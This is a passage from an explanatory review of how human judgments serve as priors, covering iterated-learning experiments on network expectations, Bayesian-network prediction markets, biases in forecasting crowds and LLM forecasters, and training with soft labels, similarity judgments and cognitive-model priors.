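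To test the method against a known answer, Sanborn and Griffiths taught participants to tell farmed fish from ocean fish by height. The heights of the farmed fish followed a bell curve chosen by the experimenters. Participants then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm, and the averages of the resulting samples matched the trained averages well. The spreads tended to be too wide, perhaps because people misjudged heights. The results cover 40 of the 50 recruits. Eight of the ten left out had chains that never crossed, so the results show how well the method works when it visibly converges.

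### What people expect of networks

Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023), in *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, used a similar chain to measure expectations about whole networks. Participants saw a group of students, learned that some pairs were friends and some were not, and drew the remaining friendships. The computer then hid a random selection of the pairs and passed the drawing to someone else. Other participants did the same for friendships between co-workers, borders between city neighbourhoods or trails between sites in a nature park. The names were fictitious and gave no clues.

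The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each could contribute to 16 chains, and each chain had 12 people. After removing careless work, Bravo-Hermsdorff kept 1,219 of 1,491 participants and 15,862 drawings. The main results cover networks of four to eight nodes, because people lost interest in larger ones.

Twelve steps may be too few for a chain to settle. Bravo-Hermsdorff therefore searched for the prior that made all the responses most probable, given what each participant had seen, instead of counting the networks at the ends of the chains. *Quantifying Humans' Priors Over Graphical Representations of Tasks* (Bravo Hermsdorff, Pereira and Niv, 2018) reports simulations in which this method recovered a known prior more accurately than counting did, even with long chains. But the simulated participants all followed Bayes' rule and shared one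 prior, which may not be true of real participants.

In all four settings, people expected a smaller share of the possible connections to exist in networks with more nodes, though they expected slightly more connections per node. One of the rules for removing careless work may have contributed a little to the decline in this share. When more than five pairs were hidden, the rule discarded drawings in which the participant had connected fewer than 1/n of those pairs, where n is the number of nodes. The minimum was therefore 20% for five nodes but 12.5% for eight. All the rules together removed only 11% of drawings, so they are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

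In all four settings, people also expected connections to be spread evenly in networks of four or five nodes and concentrated around a few hubs in networks of six or more.

The two domains differed in how strongly their connections clustered into triangles. In a social network, a triangle forms when two friends of the same person are also friends with each other. Some triangles arise by chance (if each connection independently has a 40% chance of existing, three given people form one 6.4% of the time), so Bravo-Hermsdorff measured how many more there were than the density of connections and the hubs would produce. This excess was clearly larger for students and co-workers than for neighbourhoods and trails.

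Real friendships are well known to form triangles, so the direction of this prior is right. The experiment could not show whether its strength is right, because the participants were completing networks that did not exist. Bravo-Hermsdorff leaves the comparison with real networks to later work, and doesn't claim that the method's assumptions hold exactly. The study also doesn't show whether people outside this online workforce have the same expectations. A modeller could reasonably use the results to fill in missing friendships in a small data set, but only after checking the predicted share of triangles against some complete data sets.

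### Trading on a joint distribution

A combinatorial prediction market lets people bet on relations between events, such as the probability of a recession if oil prices double. Researchers at George Mason University built two with money from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The first, DAGGRE, covered foreign events from 2011 to 2013. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports that it had about 100 claims open at a time. DAGGRE's successor, SciCast, covered science and technology.

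These markets store the crowd's joint distribution as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows link the variables that depend on each other directly. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) give an example of 18 SciCast questions, on topics such as Arctic ice and sardine catches, in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*. Listing every combination of answers would take over 200 billion probabilities, but the network needs about 1,500.

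A trader changes a probability directly, and a program called a market maker takes the other side of the bet. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) works through an example with three events. The market gives D a probability of 58%, E 80% and F 22%, and D has direct links to both E and F. A trader called Amy thinks the market's probability for D if F doesn't happen is too low, and raises it from 52% to 70%.

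The market maker then updates the rest of the network. D rises to 72% overall, since F probably won't happen. E rises to 85% because it is more likely when D happens, even though Amy has expressed no opinion about it. F stays at 22%. Laskey and colleagues explain that only a logarithmic payment rule guarantees that a bet on D given F doesn't change the probability of F, so someone who knows about D doesn't need a view on F.

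Amy's payoff in each outcome is b × ln(new probability / old probability), where b, here 2.17 points, sets the size of the stakes. If F doesn't happen, she gains 0.65 points if D happens and loses 1.02 if D doesn't. If F happens, her bet has no effect.

SciCast's forecasts were reasonably accurate. George Mason University's *SciCast Annual Report (2015)* gives an average Brier score of 0.267 overall and 0.240 on two-answer questions, about 48% better than giving every answer equal probability. That comparison implies a scale on which a 50:50 forecast scores 0.5, so 0.240 corresponds to 0.120 on the scale defined earlier. The market also beat an unweighted average of its users' estimates by 18–23%, even though the market price had informed those estimates.

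These scores are for single questions, however, and provide little evidence about whether the links between questions were right. Conditional edits were usually less than 5% of all edits. The organisers then offered $16,000 for accurate forecasting to users who made at least a quarter of their edits conditional. Conditional edits rose from 7 to 67 a day, and new links rose from about one every two days to eight a day. At the end of the project, the strongest link in the market was between two copies of a question that someone had accidentally posted twice.

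*Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets* (Berea, Maxwell and Twardy, 2012), an early study from DAGGRE, compared a Bayesian network with a direct market price in forecasting whether Greece would leave the European Union by June 2012. The network's inputs were market prices on related questions, such as whether Germany would vote to eject Greece. Its Brier score was 0.000124, against 0.002455 for the direct market price, with both limited to probabilities of at least 1%. But the researchers had set the conditional probabilities themselves, and the market already put the chance of an exit below 10% when the comparison began. Because Greece stayed, any method that gave lower probabilities than the market would have scored better.

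### Paying for honest answers

A payment rule is incentive-compatible if people expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. Amy's bet has this property. If she believes 70%, moving the market to 70% gives her an expected gain of 0.15 points if F doesn't happen. Exaggerating to 80% would reduce that gain to 0.08, and stopping at 60% would reduce it to 0.10. A payment of one minus the squared error is also incentive-compatible for a single judge. Someone who believes 70% expects 0.79 from reporting 70%, 0.75 from reporting 50% and 0.70 from claiming certainty.

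Rewards also affect how much effort people put in. In a four-month SciCast trial with over 300 questions, each question alternated between periods when accurate edits could win rewards and periods when they could not. George Mason University found about three times as many edits in the rewarded periods, and each edit added about fifteen times as much information.

*Improving machine learning model calibration using probabilistic labels* used incentive-compatible elicitation to collect people's beliefs about white blood cells, then trained networks on them. The method is meant for tasks where the true label is hard to obtain. But a rule that scores beliefs against the truth needs the truth for at least some items, so this approach is better suited to medical images, where an expensive test can settle a sample of cases, than to questions that nobody can settle.

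Bravo-Hermsdorff had no true networks to score the drawings against. The instructions told participants that the networks were real and that accurate drawings would earn a bonus, but the bonus depended on how engaged they were. This gives people a reason to try only while they believe it. Researchers could instead pay people for predicting each other's answers, which the surprisingly popular rule already requires them to do.

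Even a payment rule that elicits sincere beliefs can't make those beliefs accurate. In a market, traders who are wrong lose points when questions resolve, which reduces their influence over later prices. A chain of guesses has no such correction, so if everyone overestimates how often friends of friends are friends, the chain will settle on the overestimate. Recruiting more participants will measure that shared belief more precisely but won't correct it.

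## What the records of forecasting crowds show about shared error

Most questions on forecasting platforms eventually get an answer, so researchers can check the forecasts, which they can't do with drawings of invented friendships. With enough answered questions, they can see whether a crowd keeps making the same mistake.

### A million resolved questions

In October 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a check of this kind. A team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus, the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi, and the play-money market Manifold. According to *Israeli Scientists Tried to Answer a Question* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), the forecasts span ten years and 12 domains, and people made them from hours to years ahead.

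The team compared the probabilities with how often the events happened, and overall the two matched closely. The abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, reports the same pattern across all four platforms and many of the domains.

Forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate after that mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen, an ability called discrimination. An early version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be knowable earlier and more broadly than people often assume. Early calibration is weak evidence for that, because a forecaster who always gives the base rate is also calibrated.

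A crowd can also look well calibrated overall because its errors on different subjects cancel. Suppose it gives a 70% chance to each of 1,000 events in wars, of which 600 happen, and to each of 1,000 events in elections, of which 800 happen. Overall, 70% of the events happen, but the crowd's forecasts are 10 points too high on wars and 10 points too low on elections.

Gilead's team found that the platforms overestimated the probability of events connected with military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events connected with elections. The abstract doesn't give the sizes of these biases, and their directions alone are not enough to correct a forecast. If exactly one candidate will win a race and the prices total 100%, they can't all be too low. Political prices on Polymarket and Kalshi also tend to be too close to 50%. Correcting for that would lower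 a forecast of 20%, whereas correcting for underestimation would raise it.

A million questions also provide far fewer than a million independent tests. One war can produce dozens of questions about a ceasefire, each with a different deadline, and if the talks collapse, those questions may all resolve the same way. A bias that appears in thousands of questions about conflict may come from only a few conflicts.

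Applying the same correction to a whole domain can be unreliable, as forecasts about technology show. In a tournament on existential risk, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI later made on four benchmarks. Experts in the field gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. A modeller who lowered every technology forecast would have improved the climate forecasts and made the AI forecasts worse. The four AI benchmarks are also not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI was likely to be wrong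 on all of them.

### Long shots and favourites

Bettors often pay too much for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) draws on research that goes back to racetrack betting in the 1970s. Economists disagree about whether these bettors enjoy the gamble or misjudge small probabilities. If they enjoy long odds, a survey of their beliefs should give a more accurate crowd prior than the market price, but if they misjudge small probabilities, the survey will contain the same error.

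The bias can change as an event approaches. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) examines contracts on a day's highest temperature, one for each temperature range. It groups prices by size and by the time left until the day's peak, because pooling them can hide opposite errors. For example, if long shots were too expensive early and favourites too expensive late, the early prices would not be extreme enough and the late ones would be too extreme. A single correction for all hours would make one of these errors worse.

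Overestimating a small probability barely affects a Brier score. If a crowd gives 3% to events that happen 1% of the time, the error adds only 0.0004 to its expected score. The error matters much more when the 3% serves as a prior. After news that is 20 times as probable if the answer is yes as if it is no, a prior of 3% becomes 38%, while 1% becomes only 17%. A modeller who expects strong evidence should therefore check a crowd's small probabilities separately, even if its average score is excellent.

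### Herding

People change their answers when they see other people's. Adjodah, Leng and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bayesian Learning in the Wisdom of the Crowd*, collected 17,420 predictions of asset prices from 2,037 students. Each student made a prediction, saw a histogram of the other students' predictions, and then predicted again. The researchers' best model of the second prediction was:

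P(second | first, crowd) ∝ P(second | first) × P(second | crowd) / P(second)

Adjodah and colleagues' model treats a student's first prediction and the crowd's average as two separate pieces of evidence about what the student will say next. In all seven rounds, it predicted the second answers better than the standard DeGroot model, in which people move part of the way towards the others' answers. Its average error was 1.92% against DeGroot's 1.94% in the round with the smallest improvement, and 0.86% against 2.29% in the round with the largest. Adjodah and colleagues describe no test on held-out predictions, so some of the advantage may come from fitting the model to the same data used to measure its error. They also studied how people revise their answers, but not whether the revisions made the crowd less accurate.

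If everyone sees the crowd's average and moves halfway towards it, the average stays the same but the spread halves. The crowd then looks much more certain, although it has learned nothing. For a Beta distribution with a mean of 60%, reducing the standard deviation from 10 points to 5 raises the pseudo-count from 23 to 95. A model that treats agreement as evidence, as Dai and colleagues' training method does, could therefore become overconfident because of herding alone.

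When people answer one after another, the average can also shift. Suppose the first forecaster says 80%, the next four privately believe 50%, and each of them posts the midpoint between their own belief and the average so far. The final average is 65%, although the five private beliefs average 56%. Collecting each person's first answer before showing them anyone else's avoids both problems.

### Correcting a bias that raters share

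Crowd workers also share biases even when they don't see each other's answers. One is the halo error, in which a general impression affects judgments that should be separate. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, measured it by asking workers to rate restaurant reviews and personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. Workers rated one criterion in some tasks and all five at once in others.

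Average ratings hardly differed between the two kinds of task. But when workers rated all five criteria at once, their ratings of the same text were more alike. The variance across criteria fell from 0.54 to 0.34 for reviews and from 0.56 to 0.40 for profiles.

Ito and Kashima then built a Bayesian model that gives each worker a separate impression of each text:

impression = quality of the text + leniency of the worker + chance

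rating = impression + the text's strength on this criterion + the usual level for this criterion + chance

Because the impression enters all five ratings, the model doesn't count five high ratings from one enthusiastic worker as five separate signs of quality. It also assumes that a worker's ratings are equally variable on every criterion.

The researchers tested how well the model could recover the quality of a text from a few workers who had rated everything at once. With ten workers, adding an impression term to the model raised the rank correlation with the reference ratings from 0.31 to 0.60 for reviews and from 0.74 to 0.82 for profiles. With six workers, it lowered the correlation for profiles from 0.73 to 0.67. Results for single criteria were even less stable, and the correlation for the profiles' overall rating with ten workers fell from 0.58 to 0.38.

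These estimates are noisy. On reviews, the simpler model scored 0.64 with seven workers but 0.31 with ten, although more workers should help. The reference averaged ratings from 100 workers who judged one criterion at a time, so any error they shared counted as the truth. The model can remove the extra bias from rating all the criteria at once, but not a bias that is also in the reference.

Forecasts have a better reference because they can eventually be checked against what happened. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives experts' median forecasts of political events alongside versions adjusted for the experts' pessimism. Such an adjustment works only as long as the experts stay equally pessimistic. It isn't safe to assume they will across subjects, since the forecasts of AI and climate technology erred in opposite directions within one tournament.

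### Crowds of language models

Crowds of language models can also share severe errors. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on 208 Manifold questions, each with at least 75 traders. For fairness, Douven compared each model with the market price on the date its training data ended. The models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. The average of all 15 models scored 0.266, about twice the market's score of 0.132 on the latest of those dates.

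Douven attributes the gap to the way markets work, since traders choose questions they know about, react to one another and keep updating. An earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues had found a crowd of 12 models statistically indistinguishable from 925 people on 31 questions, but those people were volunteers in a tournament and their forecasts came from a single point in time. Douven thinks the two results differ because a market is much harder to beat than such a crowd.

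The models could not search the web and were prompted to think briefly, which probably also affected their scores. Their average score was slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have received for forecasting 50% every time. The result is only weak evidence about AI forecasters that do search, the best of which now perform about as well as the best people.

Douven also tested the 15 models on 94 questions that resolved after all their training data ended. Their average forecast scored 0.313 and ranked true statements above false ones no better than chance. A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from 160 older questions scored 0.241. It tended to give larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), but a model's accuracy had almost no relation to its weight (−0.08). Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher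 forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast.

This fits the theory that a weak forecaster with unusual errors can be worth adding. But a constant forecast of 50% would have achieved most of the improvement from 0.313 to 0.241. A formula that used only the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's scored 0.243, and it can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%. The regression's forecasts did contain some information about which events would happen, since they ranked true and false statements better than chance. With only 94 questions, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the models' different errors and how much from more cautious forecasts.

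The error correlations discussed earlier, among nine AI judges and between models and people, varied widely from task to task. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a forecasting contest in which a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance, but a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. If the weaker bots' errors had been unbiased and independent, averaging would have removed most of them.

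### Who is in the crowd?

Bots now also compete directly with people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in late August. A founder told Alexander (2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

A market price cannot leave these agents out, because every trade can move it. A platform that averages forecasts could exclude known bot accounts, but a modeller can't tell whether the published average excludes them from a leaderboard that ranks bots beside people. Excluding labelled bots also wouldn't remove AI influence from the average if people consult an AI before they post. Bright Line Watch takes the simpler approach of listing the forecasts of experts, Metaculus and three AI companies separately.

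Bots that forecast well may well make a crowd more accurate, but they can also make it less useful to another AI model if their errors resemble that model's. Most of the ten years in Gilead's study came before AI agents could compete with skilled forecasters, so its results may not apply to today's crowds of people and bots.

A market can also depend on very few people. *Polymarket in Israel's Elections* (Perl, 2026) reports that a small number of Polymarket users held most of the money bet on Israel's October 2026 election. In one case, two accounts pushed a contract's price from 0.7 cents to 6.65 cents. A model that read the price as a probability would have multiplied its odds for that outcome by about ten.

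Before voting began, Polymarket gave Gadi Eisenkot a 56% chance of becoming prime minister and Benjamin Netanyahu 27.5%. Netanyahu then led in the exit polls, and Israelinfo's *Millions of Dollars Overnight* (2026) called the forecast a failure. One election cannot show that the forecast failed, because events to which a calibrated crowd gives a 27.5% chance should happen more than a quarter of the time.

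### Questions that never resolve

Researchers can score only the questions that somebody asked and that later got a clear answer. Prediction markets and Metaculus cover a small sample of questions of general interest, as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Vague forecasts can be impossible to score, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that this problem is often worse for distant events. A crowd could therefore be badly biased about the effects of a technology in 2060 without the bias showing up in resolved questions, however many there are.

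Questions that take a long time to resolve can also distort the record. Suppose a crowd gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by 2035, and 30 of them will happen. By 2028, ten have happened and those questions have resolved as yes, while the other 90 are still open. Anyone who studies only the resolved questions in 2028 will see that all ten events happened despite forecasts of 30%, and will conclude that a perfectly calibrated crowd's forecasts were far too low.

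Conditional questions leave an even more selective record. A crowd might estimate the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election, and again if they lose. Only one of those estimates can be scored, because only one of the conditions will come true. That means the difference between them can't be scored, though it's what someone deciding how to prepare for the election would want to know.

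## Training experiments on images, choices and games

A researcher can train the same model twice, once with human judgments and once without, and test both versions on the same task. The difference in their scores measures what the judgments added. This kind of comparison isn't possible with an election, because nobody can rerun it to see what would have followed from the other result.

### Labels that keep people's doubts

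An ordinary image dataset gives each picture one label, so a blurred cat that a third of people take for a dog is labeled "cat". Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, recorded how people's answers varied for 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten categories. More than 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers sorted 200 images each, which gave about 51 answers per image. The shares of answers for each category became the image's soft label.

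A network learns from soft labels by minimising the cross-entropy, which sums over the categories c:

loss = −Σ p_people(c) × ln p_network(c)

Suppose 70% of people say an image shows a cat and 30% say a dog. A network that predicts 99% cat and 1% dog has a cross-entropy loss of 1.39, while one that predicts 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. If the only label were "cat", the overconfident network's loss would be 0.01. The same formula works for a histogram of forecasts.

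Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs from scratch on 9,000 images at a time, using either the official labels or the human ones. Human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On the test images least like the training set, which included zebras that counted as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy against the official labels fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on the familiar images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the unfamiliar ones. The networks trained on human labels were much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right.

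Any method that discourages certainty might have achieved some of this. To check, the researchers took networks that had already learned from 50,000 images and tuned them further with different kinds of labels. A technique called mixup blends two images and their official labels in the same proportions, so it softens labels without using anyone's doubts. Another alternative gave every image in a category the same soft label, the average of the human answers for that category. These are the cross-entropies of two of the designs on 2,000 new images similar to the originals:

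| Labels used for tuning | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mixup | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Human average for the category | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Human answers for each image | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Mixup alone achieved about half of the improvement for VGG and most of it for DenseNet. Knowing which images had confused people added little beyond knowing which classes people tend to confuse, such as cats and dogs. On held-out images from the original benchmark, human labels slightly raised DenseNet's cross-entropy, from 0.14 to 0.17. So the human answers helped most when the network had few training images or was tested on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect of a prior.

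The claim that human labels make networks more robust needs more qualification. An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to an image, calculated to make a network fail. Under a simple one-step attack, human labels roughly halved the cross-entropy, and accuracy rose for five of the eight designs. One design's accuracy rose from 24% to 35%, but another's fell from 22% to 19%. A stronger attack, which repeats the step many times, reduced accuracy to 1% with human labels and 0% without.

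Collecting fifty-one answers per image is also expensive. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) describes a cheaper method, in which each person gives probabilities for several labels instead of picking one. Networks performed about as well with 6,200 such answers for 1,000 images as with the original soft labels, which required roughly 8.5 times as many annotators.

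Soft labels made by counting votes can hide doubt that labels made from stated probabilities would show. If 51 people are each 60% sure that a picture shows a cat, all 51 will click "cat", and the label will be 100% cat. Asked for a probability instead, each would say 60%. Neither method reveals a mistake that everyone makes confidently.

### Which is the odd one out?

Similarity judgments are closer to a structured prior than soft labels are, because they can relate any object to any other, while soft labels only relate an image to ten fixed categories. In the odd-one-out task, people disagree so often about which of the three images to pick that even a model that always predicted the most common choice would match only about two thirds of individual answers. Guessing would match one third.

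In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared a wide range of vision networks on this task and found that size and architecture made almost no difference to how well they agreed with people. A network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a correlation of 0.10 with its agreement with people. The training data and objective mattered much more, which is a reason to try including human judgments in the data and objective.

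The later study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, did this on a large scale. It started from 4.7 million odd-one-out answers that 12,340 people had given about 1,854 objects. These answers cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets, and a single choice doesn't show how close the decision was. The researchers therefore fitted a Bayesian model to all the answers to estimate how likely people were to make each choice in a triplet. In the rest of the study, "human uncertainty" means this model's estimate.

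The teacher began as SigLIP, a network that had learned to match images with text. SigLIP turns an image into a list of 1,152 numbers, x. The researchers replaced x with Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of numbers, and adjusted W and b until the similarities between images reproduced people's estimated choices. If s_ij is the similarity of images i and j, then:

P(k is the odd one out) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

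Suppose a lizard and a fish have a similarity of 2, the lizard and a leaf 1, and the fish and the leaf 0. The leaf then has a 67% probability of being the odd one out, the fish 24% and the lizard 9%. Fitting raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of 66.7%.

Next, the researchers sorted ImageNet's photographs into clusters using the teacher's new representation. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and trained a range of "student" networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. No human looked at these triplets. The method extends a limited supply of human judgments to far more images, but it also passes the teacher's errors about human judgment on to the students.

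The team tested the students on new odd-one-out answers from 473 people. Agreement rose most on triplets from three quite different categories, from 36–57%, depending on the network, to 66–69%. An individual person agreed with the majority of the other participants only 62% of the time. The students exceeded that figure because they had learned to predict the typical answer, whereas each person's answer also reflects personal quirks. On distinctions within a category, agreement rose for most networks from 46–58% to about 60%.

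The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. People usually take longer over harder choices, so the researchers compared response times with how evenly each network spread its probabilities over the three images. For triplets from different categories, the rank correlation was at most 0.18 before the training and about 0.5 after.

The networks also got better at other tasks, which matters for practical use. In the hardest test, they had to classify images after seeing one labelled example of each class, in domains such as flowers, birds and indoor scenes. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and data set, and for one network it rose 2.7-fold on photographs of pets. The networks also did better when the test images came from different subgroups of a class than the training images, such as different breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that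 models tend to misclassify and people don't, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

These before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of the human judgments from the effects of the other changes. A student also received extra training on carefully chosen triplets and learned from SigLIP, which had seen far more images with text than some of the students had. One comparison does bear on the human judgments, though it measures agreement with people rather than accuracy. When an aligned network and an unaligned baseline disagreed about a triplet, every participant in a follow-up study sided more often with the aligned network.

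The tests also favour human structure because people invented the categories. A network that places lizards near other animals will learn the label "animal" more easily from one lizard, because the label follows the same grouping. This makes similarity judgments a natural prior for image labels, and possibly for learning human values. It gives no reason to expect the same benefit on problems where people don't notice the useful grouping, such as predicting which tumours respond to a drug.

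### Similar in what respect?

Similarity between images depends on context, so a horse-drawn cart resembles a canoe when people are thinking about transport and a dog when they are thinking about animals. The *Nature* study gave each image one fixed position regardless of which other images appeared with it, and listed this neglect of context as one of its limitations. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem using some of the same networks.

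They used a data set in which people saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to the one in the middle. Each answer yields six triplets, made up of the two chosen images and one of the six rejected ones. The rejected image counts as the odd one out, and the central image is the context. In the model, the context image c determines a matrix A_c, which changes how much each feature counts:

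similarity of i and j, given c = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

With a deer as the context, the model grouped the dog with the horse-drawn cart and picked the canoe as the odd one out, as people had, but without the context it picked the dog. Across the original and human-aligned versions of three networks, using the context raised agreement with people by up to 15% compared with ignoring it.

Part of that gain was built into the task, because participants chose the images most like the deer, and a model that wasn't given the deer lacked information it needed to match their choices. Born and colleagues also measured only agreement with people, not whether the networks became better at classifying anything. The result still matters for using similarity judgments as a prior, because a fixed set of similarities averages over the contexts the original participants had in mind and may fit none of the situations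 in which the model is later used.

### When the bias is the target

Mistakes that people share are defects in the training data for the image experiments, but a model meant to predict what people will do should learn them. For example, most people turn down an even chance of winning or losing $100, although the gamble costs nothing on average.

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) predicted what share of people would choose each of two gambles. Psychologists already had a good theory of such choices, called BEAST, which combines an estimate of each gamble's average payoff with several biases, including a tendency to treat all outcomes as equally likely. For example, a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $50 is worth $4 on average, but someone who weighted both outcomes equally would value it at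 −$20. A network should learn this bias if its task is to predict what investors will do, but not if its task is to choose investments.

To turn the theory into a prior, the researchers generated about 100,000 gambling problems and used BEAST to predict people's choices in each. They trained a neural network on these artificial choices until it imitated BEAST, then tuned it on real human choices in very small steps to preserve what it had learned. The prior therefore came from a theory about people, based on earlier experiments, rather than directly from a crowd.

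A 2015 prediction contest had 90 problems, 30 of them reserved for testing. The other 60 were too few for a network without the prior to learn well, and its mean squared error was 0.0739, a typical miss of 27 percentage points. BEAST alone had an error of 0.0099, or 10 points. A network that started from BEAST and then trained on the contest data had an error of 0.0053, or 7 points.

Thirty problems are too few to establish much, as Bourgin and colleagues pointed out themselves. They went on to collect 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems from Mechanical Turk workers, and set aside a fifth of the problems for testing. Then they trained networks with and without the prior on growing shares of the rest:

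| Share of training data | Problems (approximate) | Reduction in squared error from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.023 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With about 100 problems, the prior cut the error from 0.039 to 0.016. Nearly all of that advantage was gone by 2,600 problems, and with the full data the two networks had almost the same error (0.00945 and 0.00947). The prior still saved computing time, because the network that started from it needed fewer passes through the data.

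The pseudo-count formula predicts this pattern, although nobody chose a pseudo-count. The prior's strength depended on the size of the tuning steps and the length of tuning. Bourgin and colleagues suggest making this strength more explicit, for instance by penalising the network for moving away from its starting parameters, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with their student networks.

The crossover at a few thousand problems is specific to this task and network, and a harder task or a more accurate theory would move it. Still, it suggests that a research group with a few hundred observations should benefit from a decent theory, while a company with millions of customer records probably wouldn't notice the difference.

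### Learning a game from play and advice

A world model in the narrow sense predicts what will happen next in an environment, and none of the models so far does this. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model, which learns the rules of simple video games from its own play and from another player's written advice. The player sees only coloured squares on a grid and has to work out which are deadly, which can be pushed and how to win.

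Each candidate theory, T, is a short program that gives the rules of the whole game. The agent can run the program to simulate what would follow from a move. It scores each theory against its experience, E, and the advice, L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The prior, P(T), favours simple games. For example, it gives any two kinds of object only a 25% chance of affecting each other. To calculate P(E | T), the agent replays its own moves in the theory's version of the game and counts how often the events it saw occur. For P(L | T), a language model estimates how likely a player who believed T would be to write exactly that message. Even a game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of rules, so the agent keeps 20 candidate theories and repeatedly tries changing one rule at a time. The language model also suggests changes that fit the advice.

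The agent therefore treats human advice as evidence, not as part of its prior. Suppose it gives a 10% probability to yellow squares being deadly, and then reads "avoid yellow". If that message is 20 times as likely from a player who believes yellow is deadly as from one who doesn't, the odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, which is a probability of 69%.

In the experiment, 120 people and the agent played ten games, some with advice and some without. Advice from a previous human player reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. It helped most when a game's rules were obscure and least when the game depended on quick reactions. In four of the games, players who had read a warning about a specific danger died between 37% and 67% less often. A standard deep reinforcement learning system, which learned by trial and error without a model of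 the rules, didn't complete any levels in ten lives.

About 11% of the human messages contained mistakes. In one game, a person and a copy of the agent each read a false warning that green blocks were dangerous. Because of the warning, both avoided green completely for the first three episodes, whereas other players touched it about five times on average. The two therefore did not find out in those episodes that the warning was false, which a single touch would have shown them.

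This is a worse problem than a misleading prior in the staff example, where projects kept finishing late whatever the staff believed. A player's beliefs affect which data the player collects, so a player who wrongly believes something is dangerous may avoid it and never learn that it is safe. The agent's formula makes the problem worse because it assumes that advisers know the rules and has no term for mistaken ones. Colas and colleagues leave it to later work to teach the agent to judge how reliable its advisers are.

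Colas and colleagues also ran chains of ten agents in which each agent had two lives and then wrote advice for the next. Every agent played the real game, unlike the participants in the chains of guesses described earlier. Performance improved over the generations in all eight games that the first agent hadn't already mastered, though in two of them later agents sometimes did worse than earlier ones. They attribute these declines to relying on a single teacher and suggest combining several.

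Each learner in the experiments had one adviser, so the experiments did not test what happens when several advisers agree. If an agent multiplied the probabilities of two messages that both warned against yellow, its odds that yellow was dangerous would become 400 to 9, a probability of about 98%. That would be right if the two advisers had discovered the danger separately, but far too high if both had read about it in the same earlier message.

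### Steering a search without setting its result

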